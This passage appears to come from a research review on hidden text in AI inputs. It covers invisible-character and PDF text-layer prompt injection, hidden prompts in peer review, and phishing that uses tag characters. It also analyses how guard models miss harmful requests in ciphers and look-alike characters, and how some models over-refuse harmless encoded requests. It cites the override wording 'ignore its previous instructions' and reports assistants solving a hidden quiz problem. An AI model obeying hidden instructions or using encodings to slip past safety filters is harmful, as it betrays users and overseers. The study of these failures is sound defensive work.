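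These averages need careful interpretation because three of the four versions of the test included a hint. In those three, the operator's instructions told the model that certain invisible characters were present and contained an instruction. Two of those versions also explained how to decode it. Without a hint, compliance was at most 1.1% for models without tools and between 0% and 11% for models with them. With hints and tools, it reached 98% to 100% in the most susceptible combinations.

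The hinted results show that some models can recover invisible text and will often act on it once somebody points it out. They do not show how often a hidden sentence on a web page would steer an assistant, since an attacker who controls only the page can't normally add a hint to the operator's instructions. Graves notes that a better-placed attacker might be able to supply one, for instance by writing the description of a tool that the assistant loads. It is also debatable whether following a hinted instruction is a failure, because an operator who mentions a hidden instruction may seem to want the model to use it. The results without hints are a better guide to ordinary documents. Those rates are low, but even a few percent could matter to an attacker who can send thousands of messages.

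Susceptibility also depended on the family of characters. With tools and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in zero-width characters and almost none in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed all of the instructions in tag characters but only 48% to 68% of those in zero-width characters. A filter for one family could therefore look effective on one company's models and do little for another's. Graves suspects that differences in tokenizers or training data explain the pattern but did not test this.

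Graves also tried an openly hostile wording that told the model to ignore its previous instructions. Compliance fell from 32.0% to 23.9% for Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 43.7% to 59.6% for Sonnet 4. The comparison is uneven because every hostile instruction came with full decoding rules, while the averages for the neutral wording appear to include tests with no hint. The extra hints probably made the falls look smaller and may explain Sonnet's rise.

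Anthropic and OpenAI have released several newer models, but no comparable test of them seems to be public. Newer assistants routinely run code, which could raise compliance, but training against prompt injection may have lowered it.

### Text that a page does not draw

Ordinary letters can be just as hard for a person to see. An author can put white text on a white background, and the source of a web page can contain comments that a browser never displays. PDFs offer many more ways to hide text because they store a page's appearance separately from its text. One set of instructions draws shapes on the page, while other information tells software which characters those shapes represent. Search, copying and screen readers depend on the character information, but the PDF standard does not require it to match the shapes.

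*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) identified 25 ways in which the text a person sees can differ from the text a model reads. Some involve text that does not appear on the page. In others, every word is visible, but software extracts different words or puts them in a different order. On a page with two columns, for example, a program may read down each column where a person would read across the rows. A filter that searches for hidden text misses this second kind of difference because all the words are visible.

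In March 2026, Liu and Ming tested seven commercial AI services on documents whose visible pages did not match the text that software extracted from them. Each document contained a harmless false claim or answer that appeared only in the extracted text, and the service had to summarize the document or answer a question about it. They counted a service as exposed to a mismatch if the false content appeared in at least one of ten attempts. By that lenient standard, exposure ranged from 12 of the 25 mismatches for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. Most of the effects were stable. In the question-answering tests, the false content appeared in at least eight of ten attempts for 96 of the 100 exposed combinations of service and mismatch. It never appeared in 1,260 control runs without a mismatch. The documents gave no commands, so the experiment measured whether unseen text reaches a model's answer and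 provides little evidence about whether the model would obey a hidden instruction.

Exposure depended largely on the software that prepares the file for the model. Three Anthropic models of different sizes were exposed to the same 15 mismatches. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 through OpenAI's service but 17 through Microsoft's cloud. Gemini's web chat was exposed to none when documents had 1, 40 or 80 pages, but to 21 when they had 120. Its behavior on the shorter documents was consistent with reading page images, and Liu and Ming suspect that it switched to extracted text at 120 pages to save money. Users saw no sign of the change, so a clean result on a short document would have falsely reassured them about a long one.

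A monitor that receives only extracted text loses the evidence that a sentence was hidden. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, point out that extraction discards information such as the text's position and how the page renders it, so a hidden instruction looks like any other sentence. They generated 29,322 PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. PromptGuard, a prompt-injection classifier, missed many of these instructions when given only the extracted text. A detector that also used features of the file's structure correctly classified 95.9% of 1,946 files, of which half had hidden instructions and half were matched harmless files.

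That accuracy may not carry over to real documents, because all of these PDFs came from one generator. Thienpreecha and Subramanian show that such a test can easily mislead. One of their text-only classifiers scored perfectly but failed checks for shortcuts, which suggests that it had learned to recognize traces of how they made the files.

### Invisible characters in phishing emails

Invisible characters can also deceive a filter while leaving the message readable to a person. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which documents attackers' methods, says attackers use these characters to conceal malicious material, which can support phishing. Microsoft (2026) reported a large example in September. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) explain in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* that the example turned up in a search for tag characters in email, which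 was intended to find hidden instructions to AI systems.

The search flagged about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Volume peaked at about 2.4 million on February 26 and nearly vanished every weekend, which is consistent with scheduled bulk mailing. By late March, weekday volume had fallen by about 80%, and the high-volume phase ended after May 15. Around 96% of the flagged messages came from senders whose names suggested business loans and funding.

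In a sample of these messages, the senders had put a single tag character inside words such as "funding" rather than hiding instructions to AI systems. A person still saw the whole word, but a filter searching for that exact string would not find it. The extra character could also affect a filter based on machine learning, because it changes how a tokenizer splits the word.

Microsoft reports that its other protections, such as checks on the sender's reputation and the links, flagged more than 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters. The tag characters therefore seem to have helped the senders little against Microsoft's filters, though the figure does not cover other email providers. The campaign began before the senders adopted tag characters and continued after they stopped using them.

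The characters can even help defenders, because they are so rare in ordinary mail that their presence is a strong warning sign, though not proof of abuse. The first version of the search raised false alarms on messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. After Microsoft excluded those, it still matched some harmless mail from security companies and researchers.

### The quiz with an unprinted problem

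Hidden text can change what an AI system does without looking like an attack. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a November test that used two versions of an algebra quiz. Both showed the same five problems and an optional challenge, but the extractable text of one PDF also contained a sixth problem and several instructions addressed to AI systems. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each received both versions, with a request for a complete worked answer sheet.

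Both assistants answered only the visible problems in the ordinary version. In the altered version, both also solved the sixth problem correctly. Claude wrote on its answer sheet that the problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it was there for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as "document content, not instructions", but it also included the extra solution.

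The assistants did resist much of the hidden text. Neither visibly answered a question about its own identity or complied with a request for a cryptographic signature, and both kept the visible order of the problems although the file stored two of them in reverse. The hidden item they failed to resist was a quadratic equation, which resembled the work they already had to do. A defense that looks for suspicious commands might well miss such an item, since the only suspicious thing about it is that it doesn't appear on the visible page. Howard ran each assistant only once on each version, so the test shows that this can happen but not how often.

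### Hidden instructions in peer review

Hidden text has caused disputes in scientific publishing, where some reviewers give papers to AI systems. *PhantomLint* (2025) traces the practice of hiding prompts in documents to March 2023, when a researcher used white text on a personal web page to make Microsoft's Bing return false information about him. Job applicants soon tried similar text in their CVs. By 2025, hidden prompts had appeared in theses, in preprints, and in papers accepted by ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

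*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) catalogs examples of hidden prompts in preprints. Ten were requests for a positive review, three were instructions to recommend acceptance, and three were lists of strengths for the model to praise.

Evidence on whether such prompts work is mixed. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tried a prompt from a real preprint and found no clear effect, because the model gave a very positive review even without it and still mentioned weaknesses when told not to. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) ran tests on real review data and, according to a summary in a later paper, *ChatGPT* (2025), found that simple white text sometimes produced perfect acceptance scores, though many models leaned toward acceptance anyway. These results are compatible if the effect depends on how critical the model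 would have been without the prompt.

The organizers of the ICML 2026 conference have since used hidden text themselves, adding instructions to every submitted paper that told a model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs, so a human reviewer was very unlikely to use the right two by chance. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time in tests before the deadline.

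The organizers acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, and a person checked every suspected case. They found 795 reviews that broke the rule, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. They also rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule. The number of reviews found probably understates the use of AI, because the method mainly catches people who upload a paper and copy the answer. Anyone who knows about the hidden text can remove it.

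NeurIPS, another large AI conference, adopted the approach later in 2026. *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that one NeurIPS reviewer, Sören Auer, saw some of the prompts because he sometimes converts papers to Word documents. He assumed that the authors had inserted them and initially rejected the first paper, but withdrew his objection after finding hidden prompts in a second one. Text hidden in one program can therefore be visible in another, and a person who finds it can't easily tell who put it there.

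### Marking text to learn whether a model trained on it

Invisible characters survive in training data, so they can also help protect written work. Writers and publishers often can't find out whether a company has used their work for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller collection of text. Li and colleagues developed a way to check. The owner inserts a two-part invisible mark throughout a set of documents before releasing them. Later, the owner gives a suspect model passages that contain the first part and checks whether it produces the second. A model that never trained on the documents is very unlikely to do so.

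To limit false accusations, the owner picks the mark at random from K candidates and keeps the rest unused as decoys. The test makes an accusation only if the real mark gets more matches than every decoy. If the model never saw the documents, the real mark is no more likely to come first than any other, so:

false-positive rate ≤ 1/K

With 99 decoys, the rate is at most 1%. The researchers tried the method on two open models with seven billion parameters, using blog posts, poems and news articles. In most tests, 40 of the 1,000 training documents had marks. The method detected 96.7% of the marks that the models had trained on, and no decoy produced a match in more than 100,000 attempts.

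If n attempts to find a mark were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of missing it every time would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. For one model trained on blog posts, p was 0.28, so the chance of 40 failures would be 0.72⁴⁰, or about two in a million. But attempts with the same mark are not independent. One mark in the news articles never came back, although the chance of that under the formula was practically zero. An owner should therefore treat a negative result with more caution than the formula suggests.

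The method also fails if a developer deliberately strips the characters or has another model rewrite the text before training. Either step can hide that the documents were used but should not lead to a false accusation. Li and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, in which a small set of documents can leave a strong trace. They do not claim that the marks would survive the much larger training run that first produces a model.

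## When a guard passes encoded text, did it fail to read it or fail to act on it?

A guard may block a request in plain language but pass the same request in a cipher, in look-alike characters or with invisible characters between its letters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this the decode gap in *Blind, Not Weak*. In one of their tests, guards blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain text but only 43.4% of the same requests embedded in computer code, a gap of 54 percentage points.

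A decode gap can come from a reading failure or an enforcement failure. In a reading failure, the guard classifies the encoded text without recovering its harmful content. In an enforcement failure, the guard's activations distinguish the request from a harmless one, but the guard still returns "safe".

If a guard can read encoded text but fails to act on it, more training on which verdicts to give can fix the problem, because only the decision is wrong. The same training does little if the guard can't read the text. In that case, the developer needs a guard that can read the encoding, or a way to decode the text first. The distinction is less clear in practice, since enough training on encoded examples might also teach a guard to read a simple encoding.

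A developer cannot tell from block rates which failure occurred, and even a guard with no decode gap may not have read the text. In the code test, Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of harmful requests both in plain text and embedded in code. But it also blocked 61% of harmless requests embedded in code, compared with 10% in plain text, so it was probably reacting in part to the code itself.

The clearest reading failures happen when the content never reaches the guard. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, submitted 100 plainly written harmful requests as text and then as pictures of the same words. WildGuard, an open guard, blocked all 100 as text and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81, but neither blocked any of the pictures. They also blocked none of 200 harmless pictures, because both guards accept only text and the software dropped the image before calling them. A guard that can read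 images blocked 99 of the harmful requests in each form. Failures on encoded text are harder to diagnose because every character reaches the guard, but the guard may or may not understand what the text says.

### Looking inside two guards

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, probed the activations of Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion) to answer this question. They used 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognizing the topic. They encoded each prompt in 19 ways. Twelve were ciphers or character codes, two changed the order of letters or words, and five changed only the surface of the text, for example with look-alike or invisible characters. Each encoded prompt came with a short note naming the encoding.

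The researchers took two measurements from a single run of the guard on each prompt. One was the verdict, which they read from the scores the guard gave to "safe" and "unsafe". The other came from a probe that they had trained to separate harmful from harmless prompts in plain text and then applied unchanged to the encoded versions. A probe trained on encoded prompts could succeed by picking up any difference between the two sets, even if the guard had decoded nothing. Combining the two measurements gives four possible outcomes:

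| | Guard blocks the prompt | Guard passes the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds harmful content | The guard works as intended | Enforcement failure |
| Probe finds none | The guard may be reacting to the encoding's appearance | Reading failure |

If the probe does not work reliably on an encoding, the outcome is "unmeasured". A null result may mean only that the probe itself is inadequate, so it does not establish that the guard failed to read the text.

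The researchers measured the probe's performance with AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tested the probe at 64 places in each guard, two positions in each of 32 layers, and kept the one with the highest score.

### How the controls shrank the result

The probe appeared to work on most encodings until Zhang and colleagues checked what else it could be detecting. The table shows how many of the 19 encodings remained measurable after each check.

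| Check | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | What the check removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels freely | 17 | 12 | Results that chance could produce |
| Shuffle only among prompts of similar length | 6 | 7 | Probes that read the length of the prompt |
| Compare with encodings that nobody expects the guard to read | 4 | 4 | Probes that read other surface features |
| Test on prompts that the probe has not seen | 3 | 4 | Probes that recognize particular prompts |

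The usual test of a probe is to shuffle the "harmful" and "harmless" labels many times and check whether the real labels give a better score. Taking the best score from 64 places makes a high score by luck more likely, so the researchers also took the best of the 64 scores for each of 200 shuffles. If they had stopped after this test, they would have concluded that both guards can read most of the ciphers and let nearly all of the harmful requests through.

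Length explained much of this apparent success. The harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and the encodings preserved the difference. Ranking the prompts by length alone gives a score of 0.65. When the researchers shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length, the shuffled labels stayed correlated with length, so a probe had to do better than length alone to pass.

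The next check used encodings that the guards almost certainly could not read. The researchers asked each guard's base model, the general-purpose model behind the guard, to write out the encoded prompts in plain text. Llama Guard's base model never succeeded with 12 of the encodings, and WildGuard's never succeeded with 14. If the guards share these limits, whatever the probe picks up there must be something other than decoded content. The probe's scores on those encodings therefore set a minimum for all the others:

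minimum = average score + 2 × standard deviation

This removed the largest result in the first analysis. For one simple cipher, Llama Guard had seemed to represent 77 of 100 harmful prompts while blocking none of them, although its base model could not decode the cipher. Three encodings on WildGuard had looked similar, at 76, 69 and 66. Here, a high probe reading with a block rate of zero was a sign of a false result, not an enforcement failure.

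The base models also show that the ordinary shuffling test produced many false positives. Llama Guard's base model could read only 7 encodings, so at least 10 of the 17 that passed the test were false positives. For WildGuard, at least 7 of 12 were. Matching for length cut these figures to 1 for Llama Guard and 3 for WildGuard.

The last check tested whether the probe was relying on memory. The probe had learned from the plain versions of the same 200 prompts, so it could recognize a familiar prompt in disguise without detecting anything harmful in it. The researchers trained it on half of the prompts, tested it on encoded versions of the other half, and averaged the scores over 200 random splits. The highest score fell from 0.985 to 0.845. For Llama Guard, one more encoding fell below the minimum of 0.707: full-width letters, the wide forms used alongside Chinese and Japanese characters.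 Its average score was 0.706, but scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 between splits, so the difference means little. The minimum could not have exposed the memory problem, because it came from encodings the guard could not read, and a probe can recognize a prompt only when the guard can partly read it.

These checks test the probe but not the guard's verdicts. A guard might block a prompt because of the note announcing an encoding, so the researchers also put the notes in front of plain text. They adapted this design from *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), which found that probes meant to detect whether a model knows it is being tested mostly tracked the format of the tests. The notes had little effect, but the comparison showed that WildGuard blocked harmless plain text more often than the attack. It blocked 25 of 100 harmful prompts written with combining marks, which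 are accents added to letters, compared with 44 of 100 harmless plain prompts with the same note and 45 without it. This made its verdicts on the attack unusable, so the researchers dropped this case too. It had been the largest one left, with 56 apparent enforcement failures per 100 prompts.

### What survived

Three encodings remained for each guard. One of them, reversed word order, leaves every word intact and served only as a comparison. The researchers counted a harmful prompt as represented if its probe score was higher than those of 75% of the harmless prompts in the same encoding. All figures in the table are per 100 harmful prompts.

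| Guard | Encoding | Blocked | Represented but passed (range across splits) | A quarter of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Look-alike characters | 92 | 3.3 (0–8) | 2.0 |
| | Invisible characters | 83 | 8.1 (2–16) | 4.3 |
| | Reversed word order | 65 | 5.0 (0–14) | 8.8 |
| WildGuard | Look-alike characters | 75 | 4.1 (0–10) | 6.3 |
| | Invisible characters | 71 | 6.8 (2–14) | 7.3 |
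| | Reversed word order | 73 | 2.7 (0–8) | 6.8 |

With invisible characters, Llama Guard appeared to represent about 8 in 100 harmful prompts but still passed them, and WildGuard did the same with about 7 in 100. This was the only encoding for which the range excluded zero on both guards. In plain text, Llama Guard blocked about 98 in 100 of the same prompts and WildGuard about 99, so the decode gap for invisible characters was about 15 points for Llama Guard and 28 for WildGuard.

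Zhang and colleagues treat these counts as lower bounds because a probe trained on half of the prompts misses some real cases. But the probe can also overcount, since by definition a quarter of the harmless prompts score above the threshold. If a guard had represented none of the harmful prompts it passed, about a quarter of them would probably still count as represented, which gives the expected counts in the last column. Llama Guard's 8.1 is almost twice the expected 4.3, while WildGuard's 6.8 is slightly below the expected 7.3. The evidence for an enforcement failure is therefore modest for Llama Guard and weak for WildGuard.

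The prompts that passed may also be the ones the guard read least well. Across the surviving encodings, the probe counted 63% to 79% of all harmful prompts as represented. Among prompts with invisible characters that got through, it counted only about 48% for Llama Guard and 23% for WildGuard. Reading failures may explain many of these passes, even though both guards can usually handle this encoding.

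The decode gap was almost total on true ciphers. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful prompts in any cipher, and for most ciphers they blocked none. What the guards had read could not be measured because no cipher passed the checks. A reading failure seems more likely for the ciphers that the base models could not decode, but this is inferred from what those models could write out. The guards might hold some of the content in a form that a simple probe cannot detect.

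Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 harmful prompts in full-width letters and WildGuard blocked none, although both received the same characters. The probe failed the checks on both guards for this encoding, so the reason for the difference is unknown.

The researchers found little sign that either guard blocks text merely because it looks encoded. In the six surviving cases, at most 1 prompt in 100 was blocked without the probe finding harmful content. This finding is less certain than the others because it relies on a lenient threshold and a probe that had already seen the prompts. At the stricter threshold, testing on unseen prompts raised the count from at most 4 to between 7 and 26. A simpler outside check is the harm gap, which *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) defines as the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones.

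All of these results come from two older guards and one set of English prompts. The scores that still met their minimums exceeded them by only 0.05 to 0.14, so another hidden flaw as large as the memory problem could invalidate more of the results.

### Present in the activations, but used?

A probe can show that information is present in a guard's activations, but not that the guard uses it to reach a verdict. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in a Gemma 2 model that they had told to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They broke the model's activations into thousands of components, called features, and removed small groups of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random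 features changed 1%. The difference was smaller on statements that the researchers had not used to choose the features, at 12% against 9%. Still, some of the information a probe detects evidently has little effect on the model's answers.

The effect can also depend on the layer. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026), harmful and harmless requests were almost perfectly separable at one early layer of an audio model, yet removing the difference there had about a seventieth of the effect it had at a later layer.

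Zhang and colleagues propose removing the direction their probe reads and checking whether the guard's verdict changes. A change would be good evidence that the guard uses the information, but no change would be hard to interpret, because the same information may also exist elsewhere in the activations. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a case where removing a probe's direction affected behavior without erasing the information.

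A probe may also detect something other than harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, then replaced the harmful content in the test prompts with harmless content and kept the sentence structure. For example, a question about making a weapon became one about making bread. The probes labeled only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts correctly. They had mostly learned the phrasing of harmful requests in the training data, along with certain alarming words. The matched prompts in *Unread or Unenforced?* reduce this risk but may not eliminate it, because prompts on the same topic can still be phrased differently.

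Two other experiments strengthen the case that a model can represent a danger without acting on it, though neither used encoded text. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, gave three guards pairs of records in which an AI agent used a tool. Both records in a pair had the same messages and final action, but one left out information from the tool's description, and this omission made the action unsafe. The guards' own scores ranked the unsafe record higher no more often than chance, but a reading of their activations ranked it higher in up to 94% of pairs. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool that the agent never used, the reading's accuracy fell to near chance, so it was not merely detecting the edit.

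The signal was strongest in the middle layers and faded toward the last, where a guard produces its verdict. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had already argued in *LLM Safety From Within* that guards leave useful information in their inner layers unused. But Jiao and Anderson found their signal by comparing safe and unsafe pairs of the same kind, so their result shows that the two are separable inside the guard, not that the guard had classified one of them as unsafe.

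A monitor built on such signals may also do less well on new kinds of cases. Jiao and Anderson trained a simple probe on a general-purpose model's activations and compared it with existing guards on six sets of agent records, using a 0-to-100 score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The probe averaged 80.7 and the best guard 62.3. When they left each set out of the probe's training in turn, the probe averaged 62.6 and the best guard 61.1. Nearly all of the probe's advantage came from training on similar cases, although a more elaborate version still led by about five points.

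Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, asked the same question about chat models. Further training on harmless data can make them refuse less, either because they no longer recognize harmful requests or because they recognize them and answer anyway. The team trained probes on eight original models and applied them unchanged to 138 retrained versions, 84 of which had become at least 10 percentage points more likely to comply with harmful requests.

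At the end of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. A few tokens later, just before the model starts to answer, the versions that had become more compliant kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. This resembles what Wolf and colleagues found with retokenization, where the refusal signal faded more than the signal about the topic.

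The harmful and harmless requests in this experiment came from different collections, and Wang and colleagues found that probes learn phrasing under that condition. Cao and colleagues saw the same pattern in requests of matched length and in requests from new sources, though the probes were weaker on the new sources from the start. Their evidence for an enforcement failure is much stronger than the evidence from encoded text, but it also comes from probes and does not show that the models use the information the probes detect.

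### What a weaker filter cannot guarantee

Better training might fix a failure to act on encoded text, but some failures to read it happen because the guard has too little computing power. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about filters that check prompts before a model receives them. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, even though the harmful ones make the model produce harmful output. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version of the theorem, which applies only where its assumptions hold.

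| Assumption | What the theorem leaves open |
|---|---|
| The filter uses much less computing than the model | A filter with comparable computing might work |
| The filter cannot see the model's weights or activations | A monitor that reads them might work |
| The proof may choose the model | A filter might work well for the particular model it protects |
| The filter must accept most harmless prompts | A filter could block nearly everything, at the cost of being useless |
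| Puzzles exist that are quick to make but take a set amount of computing to solve | The proof would fail if no such puzzles existed, though cryptographers widely assume that they do |

Ball and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way. The theorem still holds, because a filter that worked on every model would also have to work on that one. But the theorem can't be used to estimate how often a real guard will fail. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the proof by suggesting that any filter-based system, present or future, can be broken.

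The theorem still matters in practice because guards are usually much smaller than the models they protect. Zhang and colleagues report that Fairoze and others later exploited this size difference to defeat four production systems and fourteen open guards. Their prompts were designed so that guards would fail to read them, whereas *Unread or Unenforced?* used 19 ordinary encodings that a guard might or might not be able to read.

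A related theorem about filters that check a model's output holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model, but only where harm is itself hard to judge. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. The theorem does not imply that openly dangerous output is hard to recognize.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering needs computing comparable to the model's own, as well as access to its internals. A guarantee against every attack would require both, but the theorem does not show that both would be enough. It also doesn't rule out monitors that use little compute to read the model's activations, such as probes, though Wolf and colleagues' results with retokenization show that these are not guaranteed to work either.

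## Does a high refusal rate on encoded requests show that a model is safe?

A high refusal rate on encoded harmful requests does not show that a model is safe, because a model that refuses everything in that encoding would score just as well. Most tests of this kind send only harmful requests, so they cannot distinguish a model that detected the harmful content from one that refused because of the unusual format. Testers can address this by also sending harmless requests in the same encoding and calculating the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones.

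The gap between a model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests is 1 if it refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, and 0 if it refuses both equally often. A model that refuses everything and one that answers everything both have a gap of 0, so testers need to report the two rates as well as the difference.

### Adding the harmless requests

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* measured the harm gap in four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. It used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. Each model received them in plain text and in look-alike characters, inside a short template stating that the text was encoded. In the table, 0.92 means the model refused 92 of 100 requests.

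| Model | Harmful: plain | Harmful: look-alike | Harmless: plain | Harmless: look-alike | Gap: plain | Gap: look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | +0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | +0.81 | +0.61 |
| Tülu 3 (8B) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | +0.79 | +0.45 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | +0.37 | +0.28 |

On look-alike text, all four models refused between 91% and 99% of harmful requests, so the usual test, which includes only harmful requests, would rate them about equally safe. Four identical models would typically differ by about 4 percentage points by chance, so the 8-point spread is weak evidence about which model is better. The models also refused between 30% and 99% of harmless requests. The usual test would even rank Llama, which had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones,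 above Qwen, which still mostly distinguished them.

Mistral's result is the most misleading. Its refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 38% to 91% when they were encoded, but its refusal rate for harmless requests rose even more, so the increase doesn't show that the model became safer. The gap between the two rates shrank in all four models, though Mistral's was the only decrease small enough to be chance.

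A model might refuse more harmless requests because they are harder to decode. To check this, the researchers asked the models to decode the requests and restate them. Success rates for harmful and harmless text were within 2 points of each other in 15 of 16 combinations of model and encoding. Llama could usually decode look-alike text when asked, but its refusals no longer depended on the text's content.

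### How much of the effect comes from the template

The encoded requests differed from the plain ones in both their characters and their template. The researchers added a third condition, plain text inside the template used for the encoded requests, to separate the two effects. These figures come from a separate run and differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Harmless refused: plain | Template only | Template and look-alikes | Gap: plain | Template only | Template and look-alikes |
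|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.99 | +0.83 | +0.16 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.33 | +0.82 | +0.80 | +0.55 |
| Tülu 3 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.50 | +0.80 | +0.52 | +0.43 |
| Mistral | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.64 | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.27 |

Llama's gap fell by 0.84, and 0.67 of that came from adding the template while the characters were unchanged. For Qwen, the template accounted for only 0.02 and the character changes for 0.25. If the template had not been tested on unencoded text, the whole drop in both models would have looked like an effect of the encoding.

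The split is only approximate. When the template surrounds plain text, its statement that the text is encoded is false, which may itself look suspicious. The study also didn't test look-alike characters without that statement, which is what a model would receive if a user unknowingly pasted such text.

Detectors can make the same mistake as Llama. One in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) flagged 78% of harmless prompts placed in an attack template. Once such prompts were added to its training data, it flagged none of them and still caught every harmful one.

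### A second encoding with a different pattern

The researchers tried seven encodings, but only two passed their checks on more than one model. The other was the mathematical bold alphabet, whose characters look like ordinary bold letters but have their own codes. Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones in this alphabet, a gap of 0.18 instead of zero. Qwen's gap was 0.77, close to its plain-text level, and Tülu's was 0.38. How much the gap shrinks therefore depends on the combination of model and encoding, and Llama's complete loss of the gap is not a general effect of encoded text.

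Mistral refused every request written in bold letters, harmful or harmless. A test with only harmful requests would give it a perfect score, even though it could not read any of the text.

### What safety training changed

The Allen Institute for AI has published its Tülu 3 model at each stage of training, so the researchers could follow one model as it learned first from example answers, then from preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

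| | Example answers | Preferences | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: harmful refused | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Plain: harmless refused | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Plain: gap | +0.55 | +0.79 | +0.80 |
| Look-alike: harmful refused | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Look-alike: harmless refused | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Look-alike: gap | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.46 |

Between the first and last stages, refusal of harmful look-alike requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change of five requests that could be chance (p = 0.06). The harm gap rose by 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.38), a large change that the refusal rate did not reflect. But the plain-text gap rose by almost the same amount, so training did not bring encoded text closer to plain text.

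A larger harm gap does not necessarily mean that a model has become better at recognizing harm, since the gap also depends on how readily it refuses in general. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with signal detection theory, a method long used in psychology. If H is the refusal rate on harmful requests and F the rate on harmless ones:

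d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means the model separates harmful from harmless requests better, and a lower c means it refuses more readily.

When these formulas are applied to the Tülu figures, with a standard correction for rates near 0 or 100%, the training seems mainly to have made the model less quick to refuse. From the first stage to the last, c rises by about 0.9 in plain text and 0.75 in look-alike text. In plain text, d′ is about 2.7 at both stages. In look-alike text, it goes from 1.4 to 1.6, a difference that chance could easily produce with 100 requests of each kind. The training still helped users, because the final model refused 31 fewer harmless look-alike requests per 100, but these results are weak evidence that the model got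 better at recognizing harmful requests in look-alike text.

The same calculation shows that Mistral's d′ fell from about 1.9 to 1.0 with look-alike characters, although its harm gap fell by only 0.09. The gap understates the loss because Mistral went from refusing very little to refusing most things.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested how 13 models respond to different system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. Every model was more inclined to refuse when the instructions stressed refusing than when they stressed answering. The type of instruction had a smaller and less consistent effect on d′. The encoding template had a larger effect on Llama's d′, which fell from about 2.7 to 1.2 when the template surrounded plain text.

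### What counts as a refusal

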